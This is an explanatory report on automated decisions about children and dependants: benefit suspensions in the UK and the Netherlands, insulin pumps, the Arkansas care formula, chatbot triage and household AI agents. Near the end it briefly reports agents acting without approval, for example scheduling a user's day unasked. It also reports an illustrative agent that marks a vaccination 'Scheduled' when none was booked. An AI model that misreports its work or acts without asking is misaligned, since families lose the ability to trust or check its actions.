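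The scheme restarted in March 2026 with the payroll check restored as the first step. Besides the month's notice before a suspension, claimants now get another month before HMRC makes a final decision. HMRC no longer asks for letters from schools and GPs, and it sends the long questionnaire only to people whose first reply suggests it is needed. The matching covers ferries and the Channel Tunnel as well as flights, but excludes Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland.

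At first, HMRC opened no more than 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled each one. The cap rose to 100 in late April. By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, so the pace must later have risen well above 100 a week. Marks reported that almost half of the roughly 650 closed cases were ineligible. This early result is encouraging but could still change, since the same percentage in the first rollout rose from 8% to 41% between December and February.

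Marks also expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government had counted on. To limit the shortfall, HMRC is considering a longer period for identifying people who have left the country, with safeguards to exclude absences before the claim. An untested change to this period was one of the problems in 2025, so HMRC would be wise to test the longer period on a few cases first.

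The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, opened its own inquiry and took written evidence until 3 July (Public Accounts Committee, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, 2026). Its chair had already called the first rollout "poorly managed" and "deeply distressing" for the families, but praised the use of data to find incorrect payments (Dunton, *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*, 2026).

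### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did involve a trained model, and its consequences were far worse. Parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of a nursery or childminder. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimates, and works out the correct amount later. In 2013, news broke that criminals had brought people from Bulgaria to register in the Netherlands, claim benefits and leave again. Politicians demanded a tougher approach to fraud.

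Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authority used to score each application for the risk that it was incorrect. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The newspaper *Trouw* later reported that the model also selected low-income parents more often. The Dutch Data Protection Authority had already found in 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

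Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system did not show why a score was high. They therefore could not tell when nationality had raised a score, or discount its effect. A high score also suggested from the start that something was wrong, and parents often lost their payments during the review.

The repayment demands had a different source, the authority's reading of the law. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare fees, the authority reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. A mother who had received €10,000 and was €500 short on her own share could have to repay all of it. The authority said the law left it no choice, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable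 repayment plan.

Some of the worst treatment did not depend on a risk score. In 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the authority for stopping payments to 232 families because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud. The authority had treated the agency's clients as suspects before establishing what each had done. Parents sent documents and waited many months for an answer, without the money they needed for childcare.

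The model affected who was investigated, but the law, and the way officials and judges applied it, made an investigation so destructive. If the authority had kept the model but reclaimed only the amount that a parent had been overpaid, foreign and poorer parents would still have faced more investigations, which is unjust, but few would have been ruined. Choosing families by lottery while keeping the repayment rule would have led to debts just as large, owed by different people.

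A parliamentary committee's 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021. Tens of thousands of parents have since sought compensation, so a better algorithm alone would not have been enough to remedy the harm.

### Paying a family without a claim

Software can also help families by paying them money they have not asked for. Scotland's Child Winter Heating Payment goes once a year to the families of severely disabled children and teenagers, who often need a warmer home. Most families do not have to apply. A child normally qualifies by receiving the highest care rate of a disability benefit during a particular week in September. The payment was worth a little over £250 in winter 2025–26.

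The payment is easy to automate because an official has already made the difficult decision. To award the highest care rate, the official has to conclude that the child needs a great deal of help both day and night, or is terminally ill. The system then only has to find children with this award, check their age and pay the account already on file, so families do not have to fill in another form.

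Automatic payment also repeats whatever is wrong with the earlier decision. If an official wrongly gave the child a lower rate, or if his parents never claimed the disability benefit, the family will not receive the heating payment. They may not know they have missed it, because nobody sends a refusal letter to people who did not apply.

Out-of-date records are a large problem in other benefits. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* reports that people missed out on about £3.7 billion in benefits from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in 2024–25 because they had not told the department about a change in their circumstances. Disabled people whose condition had worsened were particularly affected. A system that pays from existing records cannot help them until somebody updates those records. An agency can reduce the problem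 by writing to families who narrowly miss an automatic payment and telling them how to ask for a review.

### Should software grant but never refuse?

A simple rule would let software grant a benefit on its own but require a person to approve any refusal. The main argument for it is that the state can easily absorb a few weeks of incorrect Child Benefit, but a family that wrongly loses the money may be unable to pay the rent.

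On HMRC's figures, waiting four weeks before stopping payments would have cost little and given some 14,400 eligible families a chance to reply before they lost any money. A family with two children receives £44.95 a week, or about £180 over four weeks. If each of the 9,300 ineligible families had two children, paying them for those four weeks would have cost about £1.7 million, less than 3% of the £60 million that HMRC expected to save. HMRC could also have tried to recover some of these payments.

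According to its internal report, HMRC also suspended payments first because this would prompt people to get in touch. It presumably did, since HMRC handled over 22,500 calls. But a second letter or a text message would also do this, without leaving a family short of money in the meantime.

The weaker part of the rule is the idea that software can safely grant benefits alone. The Department for Work and Pensions overpaid £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3% of its spending on benefits. Officials' errors caused about £1 billion of overpayments across government, and £1.2 billion of underpayments. Most of this is unrelated to automatic awards, but it shows how much money is at stake when nobody checks a payment properly.

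An overpayment can also hurt a family, because the agency may ask for the money back after they have spent it. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has admitted that, under flawed guidance, it incorrectly recorded 26,000 carers as having been overpaid Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone with a disability. It pursued some of these carers for debts. The department expects to review 200,000 cases over about two years.

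The Dutch scandal is the strongest argument against granting benefits too readily. The tax authority paid childcare benefit quickly, with few checks, and later demanded it back under a very harsh rule. By then, parents who relied on the money had already spent it on childcare.

Automatic grants therefore need a rule that the agency normally bears the loss when its software overpays a family that has told the truth. This would cost the state money, but it would give the agency a good reason to test the software before using it. The risk of overpayment is easiest to accept for a small, single payment such as the Scottish one. It is much greater for a weekly payment that may continue for 16 years without anyone looking at the claim again.

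The ban on refusals also needs an exception for fixed rules, such as the one that ends Child Benefit when a parent does not confirm that a teenager is staying in education. Few people would want an official to approve each of these decisions, because the child's age is on record and the parent can see the deadline in advance. By contrast, a missing return flight in HMRC's travel data only suggests that a family has moved away.

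Deadlines can still cause people to lose benefits wrongly. The Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m* describes a new law in New Zealand that required many beneficiaries to confirm their circumstances every year. So many replied, often by post, that staff could not process all the forms in time. The main benefits of 2,460 people stopped, although some had done what the law required. Nearly 12,000 people lost extra help, such as payments for housing or disability costs.

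The same law was supposed to exempt the Winter Energy Payment for pensioners and veterans, but nobody had written the exemption into it, so New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development wrongly suspended 16,720 of these payments. Checking the data would not have revealed the problem because the records were correct and the system followed the rule, so somebody had to notice that the rule itself was wrong.

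A better version of the proposal would let software grant small payments based on established facts, provided that honest families do not have to repay the agency's mistakes. Software could also stop a payment on a known date, after warning the family, if there are no unread replies from them. If the reason for stopping is an inference about how a family lives, a person should look for other evidence and hear from the family before the payment stops. The case for human review is even stronger when a decision would reduce a disabled person's hours of care. Some countries' laws also restrict fully automated refusals.

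### How an approver can pass on an error

Human approval can fail in benefits decisions too. In one Dutch city, a tool called Avola helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. It applies fixed rules that its developers wrote from the legislation and that legal experts checked. According to the city's public register of algorithms, the caseworker always makes the final decision.

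de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested this assurance with a method from safety engineering. They identified the harms that the city needed to prevent, such as wrongly denying someone benefits, and mapped the people, software and institutions that were supposed to prevent them. They then looked for actions, or failures to act, that could let the harm happen. City staff, staff from the municipal ombudsman and members of campaign groups helped to draw the map. Only eight people took part, and the researchers were looking for possible failures, so the study does not show how often Avola makes mistakes.

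One of their scenarios begins with an out-of-date record. Suppose a mother's partner has moved out, but the population register still lists him at her address. Avola adds his income to hers and recommends a refusal. It has applied the law correctly to the wrong facts. The caseworker knows that legal experts approved the rules and assumes that the answer must be right, so she signs the refusal. (The partner is an invented detail, but the rest follows the researchers' scenario.)

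The caseworker might also have practical reasons to agree with Avola's recommendation. One participant suggested that staff could be short of time, and that anyone who rejected it might have to justify this in writing to quality assurance colleagues. If so, refusing the mother would take less work than helping her. HMRC's temporary staff were in a similar position, because the process gave them a match to act on but no payroll records to check it against.

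The mother can complain, but the complaint may go back to the caseworker who made the decision. If the caseworker corrects the register, the mother gets her money. The same fault could still affect other families, and nobody will know unless the city compares their complaints. In New Zealand, a staff member first raised the problem with the Winter Energy Payment on 30 April. Colleagues and clients kept raising it for three months, but each report looked like an individual concern. Senior managers did not hear about it until 13 August.

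De Troya and colleagues found that the Dutch city did not track Avola's errors. In its assessment of the tool's effect on people's rights, the city wrote that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. The researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, but without a count the city cannot know how rare the errors are. It could count them without much difficulty by having a second caseworker examine a random sample of approved refusals each month, starting with the applicant's own account of her circumstances instead of Avola's answer.

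## When may a machine act on a dependant's health or care?

In the Dutch city, a caseworker had to sign before Avola's result affected anyone. An insulin pump changes a child's dose every five minutes, around a hundred times a night, without anyone's approval. In Arkansas, a formula set disabled adults' hours of home care far less often than a pump adjusts a dose, but its use led to years of litigation. Comparing the pump with the formula helps explain when a machine can safely act without someone approving each decision.

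### How a pump chooses a dose

A child with type 1 diabetes makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much causes low blood glucose, which can cause a seizure or coma when severe. *Trial of Hybrid Closed-Loop Control in Young Children with Type 1 Diabetes* (Wadwa, Reed and colleagues, 2023) explains that children under six are especially hard to treat because they need small doses, eat and exercise unpredictably, and are less able to say that they need help.

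The pump works in a loop with a glucose sensor on the child's body. Its predictions allow for insulin it has already given, and the software then raises, lowers or stops the background flow. Some pumps also give a correction dose when the predicted level is too high. A simplified version of that calculation is:

correction dose = (predicted glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin still working

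The correction factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers this child's glucose. Suppose the predicted glucose is 260 milligrams per decilitre, the target is 110 and the correction factor is 150. The child needs one unit, but if 0.4 units from lunch are still working, the pump gives only 0.6. Hard limits then cap the dose.

Real controllers are more elaborate, but many are not learning systems. Engineers write the rules and test them, and a clinician enters the settings for each child. In the trial by Wadwa and colleagues, the toddlers' pumps ran the same algorithm as the commercial version for older users, except that staff could enter a lower body weight and daily insulin total. Some newer pumps adapt. *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Zanfardino, Iafusco and colleagues, 2026) reports six months of follow-up in children using one. An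 adaptive controller is harder to test in advance, because its later behaviour depends on data it has not yet received.

### Who approves what the pump does

The regulator, the clinician and the guardian all approve the insulin pump before it starts choosing doses. In the 2023 trial, guardians also received training in using the pump, and clinic staff could adjust its background rate, correction factor and insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio.

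Doctors call an automated insulin pump a "hybrid" closed loop because someone still has to enter the meals. Jain and Upadhyay (2026), in *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Children and Adolescents*, reviewed 11 trials and concluded that these pumps reduce the burden of diabetes but are not "a fully autonomous treatment". If a father enters a full plate of pasta and his daughter eats only two mouthfuls, the pump can cut the background insulin but can't take back the dose it gave for the meal, so he will probably have to give her some sugar.

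Alarms alert an adult to step in when the pump cannot control the child's glucose. They can fail for ordinary reasons. In February 2025 the FDA advised people with diabetes to check their phones' alert settings regularly, especially after changing a phone or updating its software (FDA's *Safety Communications*). As a last safeguard, a parent can turn off automated mode and decide the doses, which requires a way to check the child without the pump. The families in the 2023 trial had separate meters for glucose and for ketones, the acids that build up in ketoacidosis.

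### What the trials found

Researchers tested the pump on a small group of young children before running a larger trial. In the pilot study, *Safety and Performance of the Tandem t:slim X2 with Control-IQ*, 12 children aged two to five used it for 48 hours under supervision and then for three days at home. The 2023 trial enrolled 102 children aged from two to just under six at three American universities. Researchers randomly assigned 68 of them to the automated pump, and the other 34 kept their usual pump or injections. Both groups wore a glucose sensor, so the trial tested the automation and not just the benefit of seeing the readings.

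Over 13 weeks, the children with the automated pump spent 69% of the time in the target glucose range of 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre, up from 57% before the trial. The other group went from 55% to 56%. After adjustment, the difference between the groups was about three hours a day. The largest gain came at around five in the morning, when a parent would otherwise have had to get up to correct the dose.

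Two of the 68 children with the automated pump had severe low blood glucose, as did one of the other 34. The proportion is the same, but three events are too few to show that the risks are equal. One child with the automated pump developed ketoacidosis after a failure of the infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin into the body.

The automated group also reported 71 adverse events, compared with 14 in the other group, which was half the size. Most were episodes of high glucose, many of them caused by infusion set failures. Wadwa and colleagues suspect that families reported problems with the trial device more readily, and note that prolonged high glucose was less common in the automated group. That explanation is plausible, but 26 of that group's 68 children had previously used injections, which have no tubing to fail, so some of the extra problems may well have been real.

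The families were better off than average and had more contact with the researchers than the other group did, which probably helped. The pump may therefore do less for families with less support, such as those that struggle to reach a clinic. Five of the 68 children never used the automated system or stopped using it.

Later trials gave similar results. *Efficacy and safety of automated insulin delivery in children aged 2–6 years* (Iafusco, 2025) reports on LENNY, a trial funded by the pump maker Medtronic in which each child used automated and manual modes in turn. Automated mode kept the children's glucose in the target range for more of the time, and no child had severe hypoglycaemia, although one developed ketoacidosis. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a small trial with a tougher comparison, a pump that already responded to predicted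 low glucose. Full automation still increased time in range by 6 percentage points for preschoolers and 14 for school-aged children.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy and safety of hybrid closed-loop systems in children*, combined the results of the 2023 trial, LENNY and one other, with 274 children under seven in total. Automated pumps increased the time children spent in the target glucose range by about 10 percentage points. The paper's conclusion that the pumps achieve this without increasing the risk of adverse events is too strong, because there were three episodes of severe low glucose with automated pumps and one without, and the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds to a tenfold increase. Time at very low glucose levels also rose by about two minutes a day, though this result was borderline.

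Studying everyday use is one way to look for rarer problems. None of the 74 young people whom DeSalvo and colleagues followed had ketoacidosis or severe low blood sugar in their first three months on a pump. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group and was too small to reveal much about rare events.

### When the pump itself fails

Recalls show problems that the trials were too small or too short to find. According to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*, a copy of an official record, some versions of Tandem's pump software could give an unexpected correction dose when paired with a particular sensor. That could push a child's glucose too low, and an unexpected dose is probably the error people fear most from an automated pump.

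Most of the other recent recalls had little to do with how the software chose a dose:

- In October 2025, Tandem began a recall of 17,745 Mobi pumps, according to RegDataLab (2025). ItsRecalled explains that the software could wrongly detect a fault in the motor that makes the pump vibrate, and then stop delivering insulin.
- In February 2026, Medtronic began a recall that included its MiniMed 770G (FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MiniMed 770G System* (2026)). Raising the pump above the place where insulin enters the body could deliver too much, and lowering it could deliver too little, as AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1751-2026* explains.
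- In July 2026, the FDA gave a recall of certain Omnipod pods its most serious classification (FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall*). Benzinga (2026) reported that the pods might deliver less insulin than intended.

A closed-loop insulin pump's software can correct a poor dose, but it cannot fix a broken pod. If the pod delivers too little insulin, the child's glucose rises and the software increases the dose, which the pod also fails to deliver. The child gets ill even though the software is working correctly. An adult has to notice the rising glucose and replace the pod, so the pump must have an alarm and a capable adult must be nearby, even if the algorithm is excellent.

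### The Arkansas care formula

Arkansas pays for help with washing, dressing and eating so that disabled and older adults can live at home instead of in a nursing home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her own judgement to decide how many hours of help they needed. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*, older people could receive up to about 48 hours a week, and younger disabled adults up to 56.

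The state then let an algorithm set the hours. It sorted people into groups using their diagnoses and their answers to questions about their needs. Most people were now limited to fewer than 40 hours a week, though those who met special criteria, such as using a breathing machine, could receive more. Nurses could no longer add hours when they saw that someone needed them.

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, had been using the programme to pay his parents for 56 hours of care a week (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*). A cut to 40 hours would have taken away more than two hours of care a day. The people who sued the state said their hours had fallen by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A 43% cut from 56 hours a week would leave about four and a half hours a day.

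*Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyer who led the case against the state, says that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the programme faced cuts. Some lay in their own waste or developed bed sores because nobody was there to turn them. The lawyer was arguing for his clients, but these harms are predictable when a paralysed person is left alone for longer.

The courts stopped the formula in stages. In February 2017, a judge temporarily barred the state from using it to cut the plaintiffs' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order that November. In May 2018, the judge barred its use for everyone in the programme until the state had properly adopted a rule. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that the public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change. A week later, the judge again ordered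 the state to stop, and then held the department in contempt for using an emergency rule to keep the formula in place.

The state's highest court overturned the contempt finding in 2019. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department appeared to have "circumvented" the judge's order (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Justices overturn contempt of court order*). The 2018 ruling was about notice and didn't decide how many hours anyone needed. A state could meet the notice requirement by publishing a careful description of a bad formula.

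People could also lose their care before their appeals were heard. In a later case, three people appealed promptly and asked to keep their help in the meantime, but Arkansas cut it anyway and they went without home care for several months. They received $120,000 each in a 2023 settlement (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023)). Formulas are also in dispute in Nebraska, where a lawsuit concerns an algorithm that has cut home care for many people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, according to National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services*.

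### Why one worked and the other did not

| | Insulin pump | Arkansas formula |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A measured glucose range | A number of hours, which does not measure anyone's health |
| Feedback | A new reading every few minutes | Bed sores or missed appointments, which the formula did not take into account |
| Limits | Caps on insulin, to protect the child | Caps on care, with cuts of up to half |
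| Human control | A parent can take over at once | An appeal or a lawsuit |
| Before wide use | A supervised pilot, then randomised trials | A statewide change without adequate notice |

The pump's hard limits stop it from giving a child too much insulin. The other system's hard limit on hours restrained the state's spending but did not stop anyone's care from falling too low. The state could have protected people with a rule that no one would lose more than, say, 10% of their hours until a nurse had visited.

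Quick feedback lets a machine correct small errors before they cause serious harm. If a pump gives a little too much insulin, the next glucose readings fall and it gives less. But if a programmer left a diagnosis out of a care formula, everyone with that condition would receive too few hours, and the formula would keep producing the same result whatever happened to them.

One argument for a formula is that two nurses may give similar people very different hours, just as Allegheny's call screeners used to decide similar cases differently. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that a federal official rejected a return to nurses' discretion. But Arkansas could have used nurses to check the formula before it changed anyone's care. For six months, it could have calculated everyone's hours with the formula, sent nurses to investigate the largest differences,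 and compared the results.

A care agency could also measure the right outcomes, such as bed sores, falls and hospital admissions. These appear slowly, so a care formula could never correct itself as a pump does. The agency would need to keep each person's hours of care in place until an appeal was over. That would cost money when the appeal failed, but cutting the hours sooner would deny help to someone who may be entitled to it.

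### AI health advice for worried parents

Unlike a pump, a chatbot only gives advice, but the person who asks for it may be poorly placed to catch a wrong answer. Suppose a three-year-old is wheezing at ten at night, her inhaler hasn't helped, and her father asks a chatbot what to do. The decision is his, but he is asking because he doesn't know whether this is an emergency. Many people are in his position, and *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites an analysis of Microsoft Copilot conversations that found questions about personal symptoms increased in the evening.

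*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Doctors wrote 60 descriptions of patients, and the researchers varied details such as race, sex and what relatives had said, which gave 960 answers. In 33 of the 64 answers about clear emergencies, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital immediately.

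The 52% comes from only two emergencies, a severe asthma attack and ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one answer the tool identified a sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then reassured him because he could still speak in full sentences. In a further test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it made no such errors in 128 answers. Across both sets, it missed 17%. The tool seems to do well with obvious emergencies and badly with those that are still getting worse, so it could wrongly reassure the parent of a wheezing child.

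The tool also recommended more care than necessary in 65% of answers about problems that people could have managed at home, mostly by suggesting a doctor's appointment. It referred none of these patients to an emergency department, so the harm would usually be an unnecessary appointment and some worry.

Relatives could also influence the tool's advice. When the description said that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the tool changed its advice in 13% of borderline cases, compared with 3% otherwise. Nearly all of the new answers were still medically acceptable, and there was no significant effect in clear cases. Even so, a parent who adds "my mother thinks it's just a cold" may get less urgent advice about the same child.

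A newer study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care in 8% of answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Each figure comes from only 50 answers. These rates are lower than those in the ChatGPT Health study, but the questions were different, so the results don't prove that chatbots have improved.

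The example patients that Ramaswamy and colleagues describe are adults, but a small child may become ill faster and be unable to explain what is wrong. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* notes that language models have sorted adult emergency patients nearly as well as experts, but that few studies have tested them on children. Real parents may also leave out a symptom that a doctor writing a test case would include. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that these tools should be judged by how they perform in actual triage, where he says clinicians currently do better.

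A chatbot lacks most of what makes the pump safe. It usually can't measure the child's breathing, and it gets no information about the outcome unless the father returns to the conversation. OpenAI had its own benchmark, which included emergencies, but an independent test appeared only after the launch. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that such tools may need a safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do.

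Hard limits are the easiest safeguard to add. *MATRI* (2026) describes an assistant for pregnant women and mothers of newborns that checks each question before the language model answers. If the question suggests a medical emergency, the assistant sends a fixed message telling the user to seek emergency care, so the model cannot override that advice or dissuade her from following it.

A limit of this kind has to work every time. ChatGPT Health can show a crisis-line banner to people who may be suicidal. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when a 27-year-old patient described thoughts of taking pills, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same description. A parent worried about a teenager could not have guessed that mentioning laboratory results would remove the banner.

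### Infant monitors

Wearable baby monitors, such as socks that measure heart rate and oxygen, sound an alert when a reading leaves a set range and leave everything else to the parent, as MedTech Dive explains. In September 2025, the FDA warned families not to use monitors that it had not authorised, because it had not evaluated them (*Do Not Use Unauthorized Infant Devices for Monitoring Vital Signs*, 2025). According to Consumer Reports, a monitor may miss a health problem, give a wrong reading that leads to unnecessary treatment, or burn the baby's skin.

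False alarms are hard to avoid because real emergencies are rare. Suppose 1,000 families use a monitor that sounds a false alarm on one night in 100, and one of the babies has a real emergency during the year. The families will hear 3,650 false alarms and, if the monitor works, one real alarm. Each family is woken only three or four times that year, which many would accept for some peace of mind. If the rate is one night in five, parents will probably start to ignore the alarm or switch it off.

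False reassurance is harder to measure because there is no event to record. A mother who thinks her baby looks pale may go back to bed because the monitor shows a normal reading. Contemporary Pediatrics' *FDA alerts clinicians to potential harms from OTC infant monitoring devices* (2025) reports that the unauthorised monitors are not approved to prevent sudden infant death syndrome, though fear of it leads many parents to buy one.

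Regulation has improved the choice of infant monitors. Owlet stopped selling its Smart Sock in 2021 after an FDA warning letter (Kindelan, 2021, *Owlet stops selling baby monitoring smart socks*). It later obtained clearance for a new version, the Dream Sock, which it described in its response to the 2025 warning as the only cleared over-the-counter infant monitor on the market. But Fierce Biotech's *Owlet Baby Care* lists an FDA decision in favour of a rival monitor from Masimo in December 2023, so parents should check a device's status instead of relying on its maker's claim.

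Clearance gives parents more reason to trust the readings, but it doesn't prove that babies with a monitor are harmed less often. Showing that would take a very large trial, because so few babies have an emergency. The insulin trials could be small because every child's glucose went out of range every day. Until such a trial has been done, a normal reading isn't enough reason for a parent to dismiss a worry about how a baby looks or breathes.

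## What may an AI agent at home do about heating and routines?

A baby monitor only alerts the parents, but a household agent can also act because it has access to the family's calendar, messages and devices. It could turn the heating up because the nursery is cold, or down because the last energy bill was high. Whether that is safe depends mostly on which actions the family has allowed and which of those need an adult's approval.

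### How a household agent works

Suppose a mother asks her agent to organise Thursday. The agent gathers the day's calendar entries, unread emails from school and perhaps some sensor readings, and passes them as text to a large language model, along with a list of tools. Each tool is a small program that does one thing, such as creating a calendar event or setting a temperature. The model works out a plan, names the tool to run and fills in the details. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the model chooses the next step. PiSovereign, an assistant that a family runs on its own hardware, allows five rounds of this loop in its suggested settings.

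The model can change the heating only by requesting a tool, and the software around it can refuse the request. A limit set in that software therefore holds even if the model fails to follow the same limit in its written instructions.

*SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for smart-home agents, says these agents combine several abilities, including working out what someone wants, controlling devices, remembering preferences and respecting the household's constraints. It also compares existing tests by whether they check that an agent asks for clarification when it should. For example, "Make it warmer" could mean the nursery or the whole house, and a wrong guess matters more in the nursery than in other rooms.

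### What is on sale, and what is only promised

Google's Gemini app can set a thermostat or turn it off, but it can't unlock a door or complete a security action that needs a PIN. Google says that home controls are "for convenience only" and tells people not to rely on Gemini where a failure could cause injury. In effect, Google treats heating as a matter of comfort. That suits most homes, but a newborn could be harmed if the heating went off in winter.

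Connecting the app also gives Gemini control of every device on the user's account, including any that the family adds later. A father who connects his living room lights in June may not remember in December that the same permission covers the new nursery heater.

Google's *Gemini for Home*, a separate product, replaces the older Google Assistant on speakers and displays. Its voice assistant reached Germany in June, while Google (2026) was still inviting people to join early access.

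Home Assistant, the program for running home devices, is more restrictive. Its built-in interface for language models reaches only the devices that the owner has exposed to it, and excludes administrative tasks. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) found this too limiting for its experiment, so the researchers connected their agent through a more powerful interface and wrote each of its tools by hand. An agent can't take an action it has no tool for, even if the model makes a mistake or someone tricks it. The researchers kept critical devices out of their test home, which was prudent but makes the experiment a poor guide to heating.

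Other products are known mainly from their makers' descriptions. Domus Next (2026), a San Francisco start-up, launched SuperNori in June as a "proactive" family agent that connects to home devices and learns a family's routines, preferences and boundaries. The company says more than 200,000 families use its earlier app, Nori, mostly for reminders and shared lists. Its press release describes no approval settings for SuperNori, so a parent can't tell from it whether the agent would ask before changing the temperature. Family Steward, the assistant being trialled in Virginia, is supposed to ask first, but that too is only its maker's claim.

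### An approval list with no rule for care

PiSovereign's family guide is more useful because it lists the actual settings. Seven agents handle the household's schedule, meals, money, school, health, chores and travel. Three actions need a person's approval: sending an email, deleting a contact and running code. None of these is a care decision, and the guide gives no separate approval rule for care decisions.

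The health agent has a "low" autonomy level and the other six have "medium", but the guide never explains what either level allows. In its example, the parents of an invented family ask the health agent to schedule whatever is needed. The agent puts three medical appointments in the calendar, then creates a task telling the parents to call the doctor and book two of them. It lists the daughter's vaccination as "Scheduled" before anyone has called. It also puts the son's check-up with his mother at ten on a Wednesday morning, when she teaches.

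These replies are illustrations, so they don't show how often the software makes mistakes. But a parent who sees a vaccination in the calendar will probably assume that somebody booked it, and may not find out that nobody did until they arrive.

The son also has a nut allergy, which the meal agent looks up before it plans dinner. The guide suggests changing the record by sending a chat message that says the allergy "has been downgraded" and that he can now eat almonds. The example doesn't include a second confirmation or a check with a doctor. The guide also encourages every family member to message the agents by phone, and it describes no rule to stop the eight-year-old from sending that message himself.

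The tools in the guide cover the calendar, tasks, web searches and memory, so this version of PiSovereign cannot control the heating. The allergy example shows that a memory tool can be just as dangerous. The software treats saving a child's favourite colour and deleting his allergy record as the same kind of action, so an approval list based only on kinds of action will apply the same rule to both. A rule about care must also specify which records it covers, for example by requiring a guardian to confirm any change to allergies, medicines or doses.

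### Can one agent serve a whole family?

Most assistants deal with one request at a time, but people who live together often want different things at once. *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025) describes the Plural Voices Model, in which one agent weighs the needs of children, older people, neurodivergent people and other adults together. Chandra and Navneet fine-tuned a small language model on public conversations about subjects such as elder care and education. They also generated more than 100,000 artificial household scenarios, 70% of them with several people making requests at once. Their app recognises speakers by voice and lets users choose among manual, assisted and autonomous modes.

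A two-hour online workshop with 12 people, including three children, helped shape the design. In the interviews, people complained about assistants they already knew. One adult said, "It scheduled my day without asking me first." An older participant didn't know why an assistant had helped a grandson with his game instead of giving a medication reminder. Another participant wanted to lock the settings so that a sister couldn't change them.

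Thirty-six people from three families then tried the app in sessions of up to an hour. In one test at midnight, four family members typed conflicting requests. A child wanted to play something noisy, one adult wanted to celebrate, another needed quiet and an older relative wanted everything switched off. Chandra and Navneet judged that their agent gave each person a considerate answer, while groups of separate models often produced nonsense. Users rated the app 4.2 out of 5.

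The comparison with other models is weaker than it looks. Another language model scored most of the replies, and a formula supplied the score when that model returned nothing usable. The formula gave every reply at least 60 out of 100 for safety, however bad it was. The ability to handle several people at once, which is the purpose of the design, counted for only 8% of the total score. A ready-made model about twice the size scored slightly higher overall, at 85.46 against 85.27. The headline safety results also conflict. The abstract reports violations in 0% of cases against 7% for the multi-agent systems, but the introduction reports 1.5% against 4.2%.

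Chandra and Navneet acknowledge that their scoring was generous enough to hide critical failures, and that they relied mostly on artificial data. Their scores also measure the wording of replies, so a kind reply to a cold grandmother could score well even if the agent left the radiator off.

### What do families want from an agent?

Wen, Liu and Yao (2025) interviewed 13 American parents and their children, aged 13 to 15, for *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*. Each person's interview lasted 20 minutes, and each pair returned a week later for a two-hour session. Parents had to imagine what their child would want from an agent, and children did the same for their parents.

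The families imagined agents working as a household manager, a tutor and a therapist, and expected safety to be part of each one's ordinary work. One boy suggested that the manager could notice when someone had forgotten to lock the door or turn off the stove. Several families wanted it to monitor health or medicines. Both generations wanted to make the final decisions about safety themselves and to talk to each other directly instead of through the agent. But they disagreed about how much an agent should know and pass on, especially about the teenagers.

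None of the families had lived with such an agent, and people often become more or less willing to accept automation once they use it every day. Most of the families were fairly well off. The youngest children were 13, so the study includes no views from small children, who depend on others for warmth and food.

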